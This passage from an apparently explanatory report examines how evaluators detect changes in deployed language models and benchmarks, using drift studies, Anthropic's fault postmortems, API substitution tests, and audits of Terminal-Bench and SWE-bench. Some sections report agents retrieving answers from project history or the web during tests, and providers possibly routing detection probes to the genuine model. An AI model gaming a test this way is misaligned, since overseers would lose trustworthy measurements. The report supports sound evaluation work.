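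The result on prime numbers depended on which numbers the researchers chose. The first version of the paper used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so GPT-4 would have seemed to improve enormously. They concluded that neither version could really do the task.

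The revised paper uses 500 primes and 500 composites, and the March version did well on both. The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who used products of two primes and excluded numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. The June version did badly on the mixed set because it called nearly everything composite and recognised only 12 of the 500 primes.

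Other measurements showed the change more directly. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version did not follow the instruction to reason step by step. A handful of replies would have been enough to reveal this. For the opinion survey, Chen and colleagues also measured ordinary scatter by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice. Answers differed between runs 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. Few studies make this check, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states the smallest change that study could detect.

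The model names included dates, so this was a comparison of two known models. If a name has no date, the model behind it can change while the name stays the same. The same paper describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under an API name that OpenAI can redirect to newer versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

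### MarginLab's 50 tasks a day

MarginLab, which has no ties to the large AI developers, runs 50 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro every day in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab uses Claude Code without a harness of its own to measure what customers get.

In late January 2026 the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over the past month's 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%, and labelled the fall statistically significant. In a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, an engineer from the Claude Code team replied that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th. The lower pass rate and the engineer's reply do not establish that the tracker had detected the fault.

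The numbers make that unlikely. If every run is an independent pass or fail, the 95% margins for one day and for the month are

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 0.137, or about 14 points either way

1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 655) = 0.038, or about 4 points either way

Two days of the fault would cover about 100 of the 655 runs. To lower the monthly average by 4 points on their own, those runs would have needed a pass rate about 26 points below normal (4 × 655/100). The tracker would have shown two consecutive days at around 32%, far below its daily limit of 44%. If the fault affected the runs on all three dates, their pass rate would still have had to fall by about 17 points. A fault that severe is possible, but it should have stood out on the daily chart. Either something else lowered the score during the rest of the month, or much of the monthly fall was chance.

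The fall could plausibly be due to chance. Several commenters on Hacker News noted that the tracker seemed to treat the baseline of 58% as exact. Even then, the monthly margin of 3.8 points only just excludes 58%. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the margin for the difference would widen to 5.4 points and the fall would no longer be significant. For a 4-point fall to be significant, MarginLab would have needed a baseline of about 6,500 runs, or 130 days, but its graph began only on 8 January.

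However, these margins are too wide if MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks every day, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel. If the within-task variance is 0.10, as found on a similar benchmark, the margins shrink to about 9 points for a day and 2.4 for the month. A baseline of about 380 runs would then be enough to make a 4-point fall significant, as long as conditions did not vary from day to day. The fall may therefore have been real, but the published figures are not enough to determine whether it was.

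The tracker also cannot identify the cause of a real fall. *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest Claude Code release and the best available model. Only the tasks stay fixed. A lower score could come from a new release, a change in Anthropic's serving stack or different model weights. To help separate these causes, MarginLab could run an older release of Claude Code alongside the latest one. If both scores fell together, the likelier cause would be a change on Anthropic's servers. If only the latest release scored lower, the likelier cause would be a change in Claude Code itself.

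Cost limits the number of runs. A co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. In another Hacker News discussion, the tracker's maker said the existing 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day through the API, or $2 to $3 per run. At that rate, the recommended runs would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day. MarginLab avoids API charges by using a $200-a-month subscription. The maker agreed that the daily margins were "quite large and not super useful" and considered the weekly figures more sensitive.

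By spring the tracker also displayed token use, running time and the number of tool calls. Its thresholds for a significant change were 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. Thresholds usually shrink with the square root of the number of runs, which would make the last two 5.2 and 2.6, so the tracker may raise slightly more false alarms over long periods than intended.

### Six faults at Anthropic

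Anthropic has twice published detailed accounts of faults that users noticed before its own evaluations detected them. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026. Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's large, medium and small models.

| Fault | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; fix began 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
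| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Faulty choice of tokens | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
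| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It could have affected a reference run on Sonnet 4, but only rarely. Routing was "sticky" (later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same server), so the fault badly affected some conversations while leaving most untouched. If it affected 0.8% of conversations, a daily run of 50 tasks would have included no affected conversations on about two days out of three (0.992⁵⁰ = 0.67).

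More runs would not have helped much. Suppose the wrong server lowers a task's chance of success by 20 points. When 0.8% of traffic is misrouted, the average falls by only 0.16 points, and detecting that takes about 610,000 runs in each period by the formula used earlier. At 16%, the average falls by 3.2 points and detection takes only about 1,500 runs, but the evaluator would have had to complete them all within the worst hour. Detection would have been harder still on Amazon's cloud platform, where the misrouted share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%.

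The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. It affected only Anthropic's own API. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a status notice, apparently about this fault, that gives its duration for Opus 4.1 as 56.5 hours. A short weekly reference run would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling in that period. Even then, the pass rate might hardly have changed, since a model can often recover from one odd word. A program that searches replies for characters from the wrong script would be far more sensitive, because such characters almost never appear in a normal English answer. Anthropic has since added a test of this kind.

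The third fault arose in the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's software first finds the most probable tokens and then chooses among them at random. On one type of chip, it found them with a fast approximate method. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared and added a workaround, which also happened to hide the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause of the missing tokens, and the compiler bug then began to affect users.

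This fault depended on the batch size, on the calculations that ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault only in Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 despite a long investigation. A reference run on Sonnet 4 would therefore have been poor evidence about Haiku 3.5. An evaluator who tested Haiku 3.5 only at quiet hours might also have missed the fault, because batches tend to be smaller then.

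The three faults of 2026 were in Claude Code and related products, and Anthropic reports that its API was unaffected. An evaluator who ran the same models through the API with a separate scaffold would have seen no change. The first fault was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic lowered the default effort to medium after its tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits. An evaluator who set the effort level explicitly, which is good practice, would have been unaffected and so could not have detected the change.

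MarginLab's tracker runs Claude Code as customers do, so it should have used the new default every day. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on the complaints, reports that the tracker still showed "Nominal" in early April. The effect on its 50 tasks may have been smaller than its monthly threshold of 2 or 3 points. If MarginLab had included days after 4 March in its baseline, the baseline would also have reflected part of the decline.

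Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, but *The Claude Code Nerf* complains that it was missing from the release notes. An evaluator who used a script to run benchmark tasks overnight could easily have missed the message and recorded the same settings as before.

Ordinary benchmark runs would not have revealed the idle-session fault, however many times they were repeated, because their tasks never include the hour's break that set it off. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it took each step. Anthropic meant to save money by deleting the old reasoning once when a user returned after a long break. Instead, Claude Code deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. An evaluator could create this condition by pausing some tasks halfway for 61 minutes. Fifty tasks can wait at the same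 time, so this would add little more than an hour to the run.

Even a test with a pause could have missed the bug, because a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, including those in which Anthropic's staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. A chart of cost per session might therefore have given a clue, if it included sessions with long breaks.

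The last fault was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt, the text that the program gives the model before the user's request. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. After complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

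In a daily run of fifty tasks in Claude Code, this instruction would have applied to every task, but for only four days, or 200 runs. Even with a very precise baseline and a within-task variance of 0.10, 200 runs would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 3-point fall. The tasks would also have had to resemble those in the one evaluation that showed the drop. Average answer length, which the instruction was meant to reduce, would probably have changed clearly on the first day.

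Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and the new instruction on the same day, 16 April, which would have made the cause harder to find. A tracker that switched to the new model at once would have had no earlier scores for it, so any loss from the instruction would have looked like part of the difference between the models. Running Opus 4.6 for another week would have provided scores from the same model before and after the instruction was added.

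### What users noticed first

In both periods, Anthropic investigated because users complained. Users work at all hours, leave sessions idle and reach servers that a small test may never reach. But their complaints are an unreliable signal. Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and Willison says such complaints are often unfounded. Visitors to Chatbot Arena also judged unchanged models more harshly over the months.

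Records of real work can make complaints easier to check. Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's computer. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that her analysis dated the decline and tied it to specific behaviour. Her team had already set the effort level to maximum, so the lower default could not explain the decline they saw. A lead developer of Claude Code acknowledged that another feature, which let the model decide how long to think, had sometimes resulted in no reasoning at all. This feature is not among the three faults listed in Anthropic's April report.

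However, such records also change when the work changes, just as a hospital laboratory's average test result changes when its patients do. A team that moves from small repairs to a difficult new project will see more failed steps even if the model and software stay the same. Fixed tasks do not have this problem, so the two methods complement each other.

Anthropic explained the failures of 2025 by saying that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous evaluations on the servers that customers use. The idle-session fault still reached users the following spring, because the condition missing from the tests was in the product, not on the servers. Anthropic then promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever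 it changes the system prompt.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A cheaper approach is to check only whether the model behind an API has changed, not how good it is. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes two cases. A provider may substitute a different model for the one it advertises, or it may keep the same model under the same dated name but change the configuration, so that today's service differs from the one an evaluator tested last year.

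Tests for substitution can work very well when the candidates are known. The LLMmap method sends eight specially designed questions and identifies which of 42 model versions is answering. It is right over 95% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. But a slightly altered version of the right model may still match that model better than the other 41, so the test would miss the change. *Referential Security* also cites a study which concluded that tests based only on a model's outputs are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

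For an open-weight model, the tester can compare the API with a local copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this with one API answer per prompt and many local answers, which keeps the API bill low. The tester gives every answer a numerical score and finds where the API's answer ranks among the local ones. With 99 local answers, there are 100 possible ranks, all equally likely if the API serves the same model with the same settings. Over many prompts, the ranks should then spread evenly. If they bunch towards one end, the model or its settings differ.

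Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, so they can compare its API only with its own past behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* divides this test into two stages. The tester first records the API's behaviour and later checks whether new replies are consistent with that record. The goal is to keep false alarms and missed changes low with as few tokens as possible. The log-probability method of Chauvin and colleagues has the same two stages.

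*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents the newest test, a low-cost one for relays, which are businesses that resell access to other companies' models. Epoch AI found that even honest providers of the same open weights can produce different scores, and a relay also has a financial reason to substitute a cheaper model. The test draws on research into language models as random number generators and on Karl Pearson's chi-squared test of 1900.

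Language models are poor at choosing random numbers, and their preferences can serve as a fingerprint. For example, a tester could ask for a random number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate requests to the developer's API and 200 to the relay. If the developer's model answers "7" in 120 of its replies and the relay's in only 90, the chi-squared statistic for that difference is

200 × (0.60 − 0.45)² × 2 / (4 × 0.525 × 0.475) = 9.0

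A value this large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Each reply is one or two tokens long, so the comparison costs very little.

All of these tests become much weaker if a change affects only some requests. The rank-based paper considers a dishonest provider that sends a random share of its traffic to another model. If that share is 10%, the ranks depart from an even spread by a tenth as much as they would under complete substitution, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many queries. At 0.8%, the share of requests that Anthropic initially misrouted, the factor is about 15,600. A test that needs ten replies to detect a complete substitution would then need about 156,000.

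A dishonest provider could also recognise the test and send it to the genuine model, a worry that commenters on Hacker News raised about MarginLab's daily benchmark. The rank-based test tries to avoid this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic, whereas the stream of requests for the single letter "x" in Chauvin and colleagues' method is easy to spot. This risk matters less when a provider does not intend to deceive, as with the faults at Anthropic. But none of these tests would have detected the three faults of 2026 through the API, because the API was still serving the same models in the same way.

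## Audits of benchmark tasks: how a fixed task changes

A stored task can become easier, harder or useless even if its files stay the same. An evaluator who reruns a reference model on stored tasks assumes that this has not happened. *Exposure* occurs when tasks or answers enter training data or guide developers' work, so that scores rise without a matching gain in ability. *Decay* occurs when a task breaks because something it depends on, such as a software package it downloads, has changed. *Saturation* occurs when every model under test solves a task, so that it can no longer be used to tell them apart.

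These processes affect a frozen reference model and newer models differently:

| Process | Score of a frozen reference model | Scores of newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Stays the same, unless the model can look up answers during the run | Rise without a matching gain in ability |
| Decay | May rise or fall | May rise or fall, perhaps by a different amount |
| Saturation | Stays the same | Stay near the maximum |

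A reference run can therefore reveal decay, but exposure and saturation require other checks.

### Defects in Terminal-Bench

A Terminal-Bench task consists of instructions, a container with files and software, limits on time and computing resources, tests that grade the result, and a reference solution that should always pass those tests. Before the release of version 2.0, people and language models reviewed its 89 tasks and looked for ways to cheat on them. Within months, its public issue trackers held more than 50 open defect reports.

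*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of all 89 tasks. One AI agent collected each task's files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. A second classified any defect and proposed a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the classification. The benchmark's maintainers decided which repairs to accept, revised 28 tasks and released the result as version 2.1.

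| Defect | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagreed | 16 | The tests required a database file to stay identical, but the instructions did not mention this |
| Decay | 12 | A broken build left the tests without the correct answer |
| Too few resources | 8 | The reference solution itself reached the memory or disk limit |

Some tasks had more than one defect. Decay was common, but it had little effect on the average score. Adding up the changes in pass rate on the 28 tasks and dividing by 89 gives an average rise of 4.2 points. Five tasks on which valid solutions had often failed account for 3.4 of those points, and the 12 decayed tasks for only 0.4.

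Decay was the only defect in eight tasks, and their average pass rate fell by 4.6 points after repair. Part of that fall may be chance, since the published rates suggest only about 60 attempts per task. One task's tests had lost their correct answer and were accepting wrong ones, which clearly explains why its pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7% when the maintainers restored the answer. An evaluator who looks for decay only where scores have dropped would miss a case like this.

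Decay can also be hard to see in a total score. Repairing those eight tasks changed the score on all 89 by about 0.4 points, far less than a reference run of normal size can detect. Rerunning each task's reference solution is a much better check, and it costs almost nothing because it doesn't run a model. Buchanan and colleagues came to rely on it after cheaper AI auditors recognised decay poorly. The auditors' agreement on which tasks had decayed was only 0.21 to 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The decay had broken the reference solution in all 12 cases.

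The reference solution can still pass after a task has changed, for example if the scorer starts accepting everything. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* therefore recommends also running an agent that does nothing, which should get no credit, and one with instructions to cheat, which should fail. A changed package might also break an approach that many models use but the reference solution does not. Running a reference model might expose that.

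The AI auditors were useful for finding suspect tasks but not for making the final decision about them. They flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 on the final list, and missed the other eight (57.1% precision and 71.4% recall). In a later trial on 34 tasks from another benchmark, Harbor-Index, human reviewers confirmed 12 of the 14 tasks the auditors had flagged. The reviewers also found an incorrect reference answer that the auditors had missed. Rerunning a reference solution cannot expose such a mistake, because the tests check for the same wrong answer.

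### What the repairs did to scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness, on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 means identical rankings. For 19 agents, that corresponds to a typical shift of about one and a half places, and no agent moved more than three.

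The stable ranking is reassuring for someone choosing between agents whose scores are far apart. It does not make scores from the two versions comparable over time, because adding 12 points to every agent's score would leave the rank correlation at 1.

Because the same agents ran on both versions, the comparison works as a bridging study. The straight line that best fits the results is

score on 2.1 = 2.1 + 1.04 × score on 2.0

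By this formula, an agent that scored 50% on version 2.0 should score about 54% on version 2.1. But the formula underestimates the new score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code by more than 7 points. The two weakest agents, both below 40% on version 2.0, scored lower on 2.1. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so fixing them gave weak agents few new successes, and stricter tests probably rejected some solutions that had wrongly passed before. An evaluator with only a weak reference model would have concluded that version 2.1 was harder and corrected strong agents' scores in the wrong direction.

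The defects also distorted measures of token use. In a conference version of the paper, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculate that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts at the repaired tasks went on work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable.

Repairing a task involves choices that affect its difficulty. The AI developer Z.ai had already published its own corrected version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Where instructions and tests disagreed, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the tests checked. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the tests check reveals part of the answer. Z.ai also adapted the containers to Claude Code, for example by installing a utility whose absence crashed the agent. It reported that such environment changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. Both sets of repairs are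 defensible, but scores on the two corrected versions are not interchangeable.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real bug in an open-source project, and its solution is graded with tests from the project's own fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning it: some tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen problems and answers in training.

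OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function by a name the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In 26 others, the tests checked for features the description did not specify. The remaining seven had other faults.

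The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If no model could solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, after rising only six points in six months.

The faulty tests did not change, so rerunning an old model would have reproduced its old score. But they affected comparisons more as models improved. They can explain at most 82 of the 300 failures of a model that solves 40% of the problems, but could explain most of the about 95 failures of a model that solves 80.9%. At that level, solving a few more problems could depend largely on guessing or remembering what the tests required.

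### How exposure raises scores

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task required a parameter called "edit_only" that its description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the Django web framework had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, but the total inflation could be smaller or larger. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the requirements, and exposure may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

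To check whether other models had seen the tasks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each one. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much the replies revealed, and a further check looked for cases where GPT-5 had given too much away. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini did so when given only a task's ID number. These results show that the models had seen some of the material, but they don't measure how much it helped. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but doesn't say by how much.

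Developers can also raise scores without any answers leaking. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of its tasks, only 14 of which took people between one and four hours. The best models' time horizons fell within that range for most of 2025. Many of the tasks involved cybersecurity contests or training machine-learning models, so a developer could buy training data on those topics. One or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the estimated time horizon.

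Developers have commercial reasons to improve the skills METR tests, so the essay does not accuse them of aiming at METR's results. The essay also suggests that METR's choice of curve creates the steady exponential trend, but this claim is weaker, as a METR employee replied that quite different curves give the same trend. One of the original paper's authors did agree that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons for caution. Training on the published topics produces a real gain in ability, although the gain may not extend to other kinds of work.

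A model may also find an answer during the test. NIST calls this *solution contamination*, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the situation the test is meant to imitate. When CAIS set up SWE-Bench Pro, it found that agents could read the later fix in the project's stored history or download the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to get the answers.

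A solution posted online can raise the score of even a frozen reference model if the model can browse the web, and blocking the site can lower it again. Transcripts would show the cause in either case.

Blocking all internet access makes some realistic tasks impossible. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allowed access but told agents not to look for solutions, an approach it describes as "surprisingly effective". Terminal-Bench still removed two tasks with public solutions from version 4.0.

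### When every model succeeds

Saturated tasks shrink the differences between models' total scores. Suppose two models both solve 75 of 100 tasks every time. On the other 25, one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their total scores are 90% and 85%, so a 20-point difference on those 25 tasks becomes a 5-point difference overall.

Terminal-Bench released version 3.0, with 74 harder tasks, partly for this reason. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% and 21.1%, so the gap between them grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points. The new tasks also cover more kinds of work, and some models changed rank. Grok 4.5, for example, fell from second of six models to fourth. The gaps therefore widened because the tasks are different as well as harder.

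For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench defined a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in five out of five attempts. Five successes from one model would be weak evidence, since a model with a 90% chance of success per attempt would succeed all five times 59% of the time. The same result from every model is much stronger evidence. Only two tasks met the criterion.

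A benchmark that is useless for comparing the newest models can still work well for checking the harness if the evaluator runs an older reference model that solves about half the tasks. But an older model may not respond to a change as newer ones do, so an evaluator who moves to harder tasks should add stronger reference models while the old ones are still available.

### Held-back tasks

A held-back set of tasks is the closest match in AI evaluation to the surveyors' reserved chain. The evaluator occasionally uses these tasks to check whether scores on the published ones have become inflated.

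PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a new government programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme will focus first on models that process both images and text.

A lower score on unpublished tasks does not by itself prove exposure, because those tasks may be harder. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro show the same problem, although both are public. The best score on Verified was 80.9% in February 2026, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% on Pro in CAIS's tests. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of exposure on Pro, where no model could recite a complete repair. But Pro is also harder by design and covers four programming languages instead of one, so nobody can tell from these scores how much of the 29-point gap comes from exposure.

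To separate exposure from difficulty, the evaluator needs a model trained before the tasks became public. These are invented scores:

| Model | Published tasks | Held-back tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, trained before publication | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| New model | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The old model had seen neither set, so its 4-point difference indicates that the held-back tasks are harder. Exposure could explain only the other 6 points of the new model's 10-point difference. Without the old model, the evaluator would have attributed all 10 points to exposure.

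Splitting one pool of tasks at random makes the two sets similar, but this comparison is still necessary. With 100 tasks in each set and a between-task variance of 0.15, as in the earlier example, chance differences in difficulty have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.15/100), or 5.5 points. The evaluator should measure the difference on several old models before publishing anything, because years later those models may be unavailable or too weak to solve tasks in either set.

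Even then, small amounts of inflation are hard to detect. If each model attempts each of the 200 tasks ten times and the within-task variance is 0.10, each of the four scores in the table has a standard error of 1 point. The 6-point estimate combines all four, so its standard error is 2 points, and the evaluator can reliably detect only inflation of about 5.6 points or more. The real limit is higher, because a new model may happen to be better at the topics in one set.

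Comparing model rankings is a poor substitute for this calculation. If exposure had added 6 points to every model's score on published tasks, the models would rank in the same order on published and new tasks. Buchanan and colleagues took their rank-correlation method from Recht and others, who in 2019 built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR and compared the order of models on the old and new sets.

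Every use of a held-back set also weakens its protection. Testing through a developer's API gives the developer the questions, and staff who read the transcripts may design later tasks or prompts around those questions.

Scores from a held-back set also reveal information about it, even if the developer never sees a question. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model on the set and keeps the one with the highest score. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, so the set no longer gives an unbiased score for the chosen version. Testing a finished model once, with no choice depending on the result, does much less harm.

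An evaluator can limit the damage by dividing the reserve into parts and using one part at a time, but this reduces precision. With only 50 held-back tasks in the calculation above, the smallest inflation the evaluator could reliably detect would rise from 5.6 to about 6.9 points.

Held-back tasks also don't reveal training aimed at published topics. If the published and held-back sets both contain many cybersecurity contests, a model that has practised such contests will improve on both. The evaluator needs tasks on other topics to find out whether the gain extends to them.

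### Revising some tasks and freezing others

The Terminal-Bench team argues that evaluators should maintain benchmarks as programmers maintain software. A typical task in version 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so no reviewer can be sure of finding every fault before release. After release, new agents find shortcuts and valid solutions that the task's writer never considered. If nobody repairs these faults, the benchmark stays partly broken until models have saturated the rest.

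Frequent repairs could leave users with many versions and no comparable results. Terminal-Bench tries to prevent this with three-part version numbers that indicate what to do with old results:

| Number that increases | Typical change | Treatment of old results |
|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, instructions, tools or resource limits | Run the affected tasks again |
| Second | Corrected tests | Mark the saved answers again |
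| Third | Documentation, or fixing the version of a software package | Reuse |

Suppose a new release of a 100-task benchmark changes the environment of five tasks and the tests of another ten. For each agent, the evaluator reruns the five, re-marks the ten and reuses the other 85 results. Re-marking is possible because Terminal-Bench saves the files an agent produces and runs the tests on them in a separate container.

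Version 4.0 needed new runs. It removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents a uniform eight-hour limit. To choose limits that do not affect the scores, the team had followed Anthropic's method of testing with generous resources.

The system has weaknesses as a record of change over time. Nobody can rerun a withdrawn model, so its results on the affected tasks exist only for the old version. A leaderboard that combines reused and new results mixes runs from different dates, and the provider's serving stack may have changed between them. Rerunning a few of the unchanged tasks on the same model would test for such a change.

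The rule for the third number also assumes that fixing a package's version does not affect scores. That is reasonable if the package has not changed. If it has, earlier runs may have used a different version, and the audit found that repairing decay can lower a pass rate by 17 points. Reference runs before and after such a repair would show whether the old results can safely be reused.

Freezing tasks makes comparisons over time simpler because it avoids breaks between versions. Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% to 33.8% between versions 2.1 and 3.0 for reasons unrelated to its ability, and no single formula converts one score into the other. However, Buchanan and colleagues note that a frozen environment becomes less realistic as the software that people use changes.

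Stability matters more than realism when checking the harness. A suitable task for a frozen set needs no internet access and has its whole container stored, so that it downloads nothing. Its tests can have known faults, as long as the faults stay the same and the reference model sometimes passes. If the evaluator repairs a fault, the task needs a new baseline.

Even a frozen time limit makes the score depend on how fast the provider's servers respond. More than half of failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from running out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in the simpler Terminus-2 harness, but most of the gap closed when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as much time. A faster server could therefore raise a reference model's score on unchanged tasks. Generous limits reduce this effect, and charting the share of runs that time out would help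 to identify it.

An evaluator can keep both a revised task set and a frozen one, as NAEP did when it separated its main assessment from its long-term trend. The evaluator uses the revised set to measure what new models can do and the frozen set to test whether the harness still gives the same results. Each time the revised set changes, the evaluator can run several models on both the old and new versions to link their scores.

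### NIST's guidance on recording and repeating evaluations

NIST released the first public draft of its guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary and apply to developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of researchers there, discusses the draft practice by practice. These are the parts most relevant to detecting a change:

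| Practice | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | Designing the test procedure and documenting its settings, including the number of attempts per task |
| 2.3 | Tracking results over time |
| 2.4 | Debugging the evaluation and looking for common faults |
| 3.1 | Statistical analysis and uncertainty |
| 3.2 | Sharing details, including results for individual tasks, and releasing transcripts as an emerging practice |
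| 3.3 | Qualifying claims about the results |

Results for individual tasks are especially useful because only they could show that repairing decay in Terminal-Bench raised some pass rates and lowered others. Transcripts make it possible to check whether a model looked up an answer or a scorer rejected a good one.

According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They use five attempts per task in their own work and want NIST to make repeated attempts a basic requirement. Their aim is to learn whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, but the repeats would also help detect changes. With 100 tasks and a within-task variance of 0.10, five attempts per task in each period are enough to detect a change of about 5.6 points.

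The researchers also illustrate why debugging matters with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Errors in its answer key made agents look overconfident, because the scorer penalised them for confident, correct answers. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own success improved.

The draft warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in which a task runs, and that these can cause "random or systematic variations". An evaluator can therefore report a narrow margin of error for a score that decay has shifted by several points. A separate NIST document, AI 800-3, applies more elaborate statistical models, called GLMMs, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that GLMMs often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. But no analysis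 of results from a single setup can estimate what another setup would have given.

NAAIMES (2026) refers evaluators of AI agents to the NIST draft and an example protocol from METR for questions about scaffolds and isolated test environments. None of the practices the Princeton researchers discuss involves rerunning an unchanged model to check the setup.
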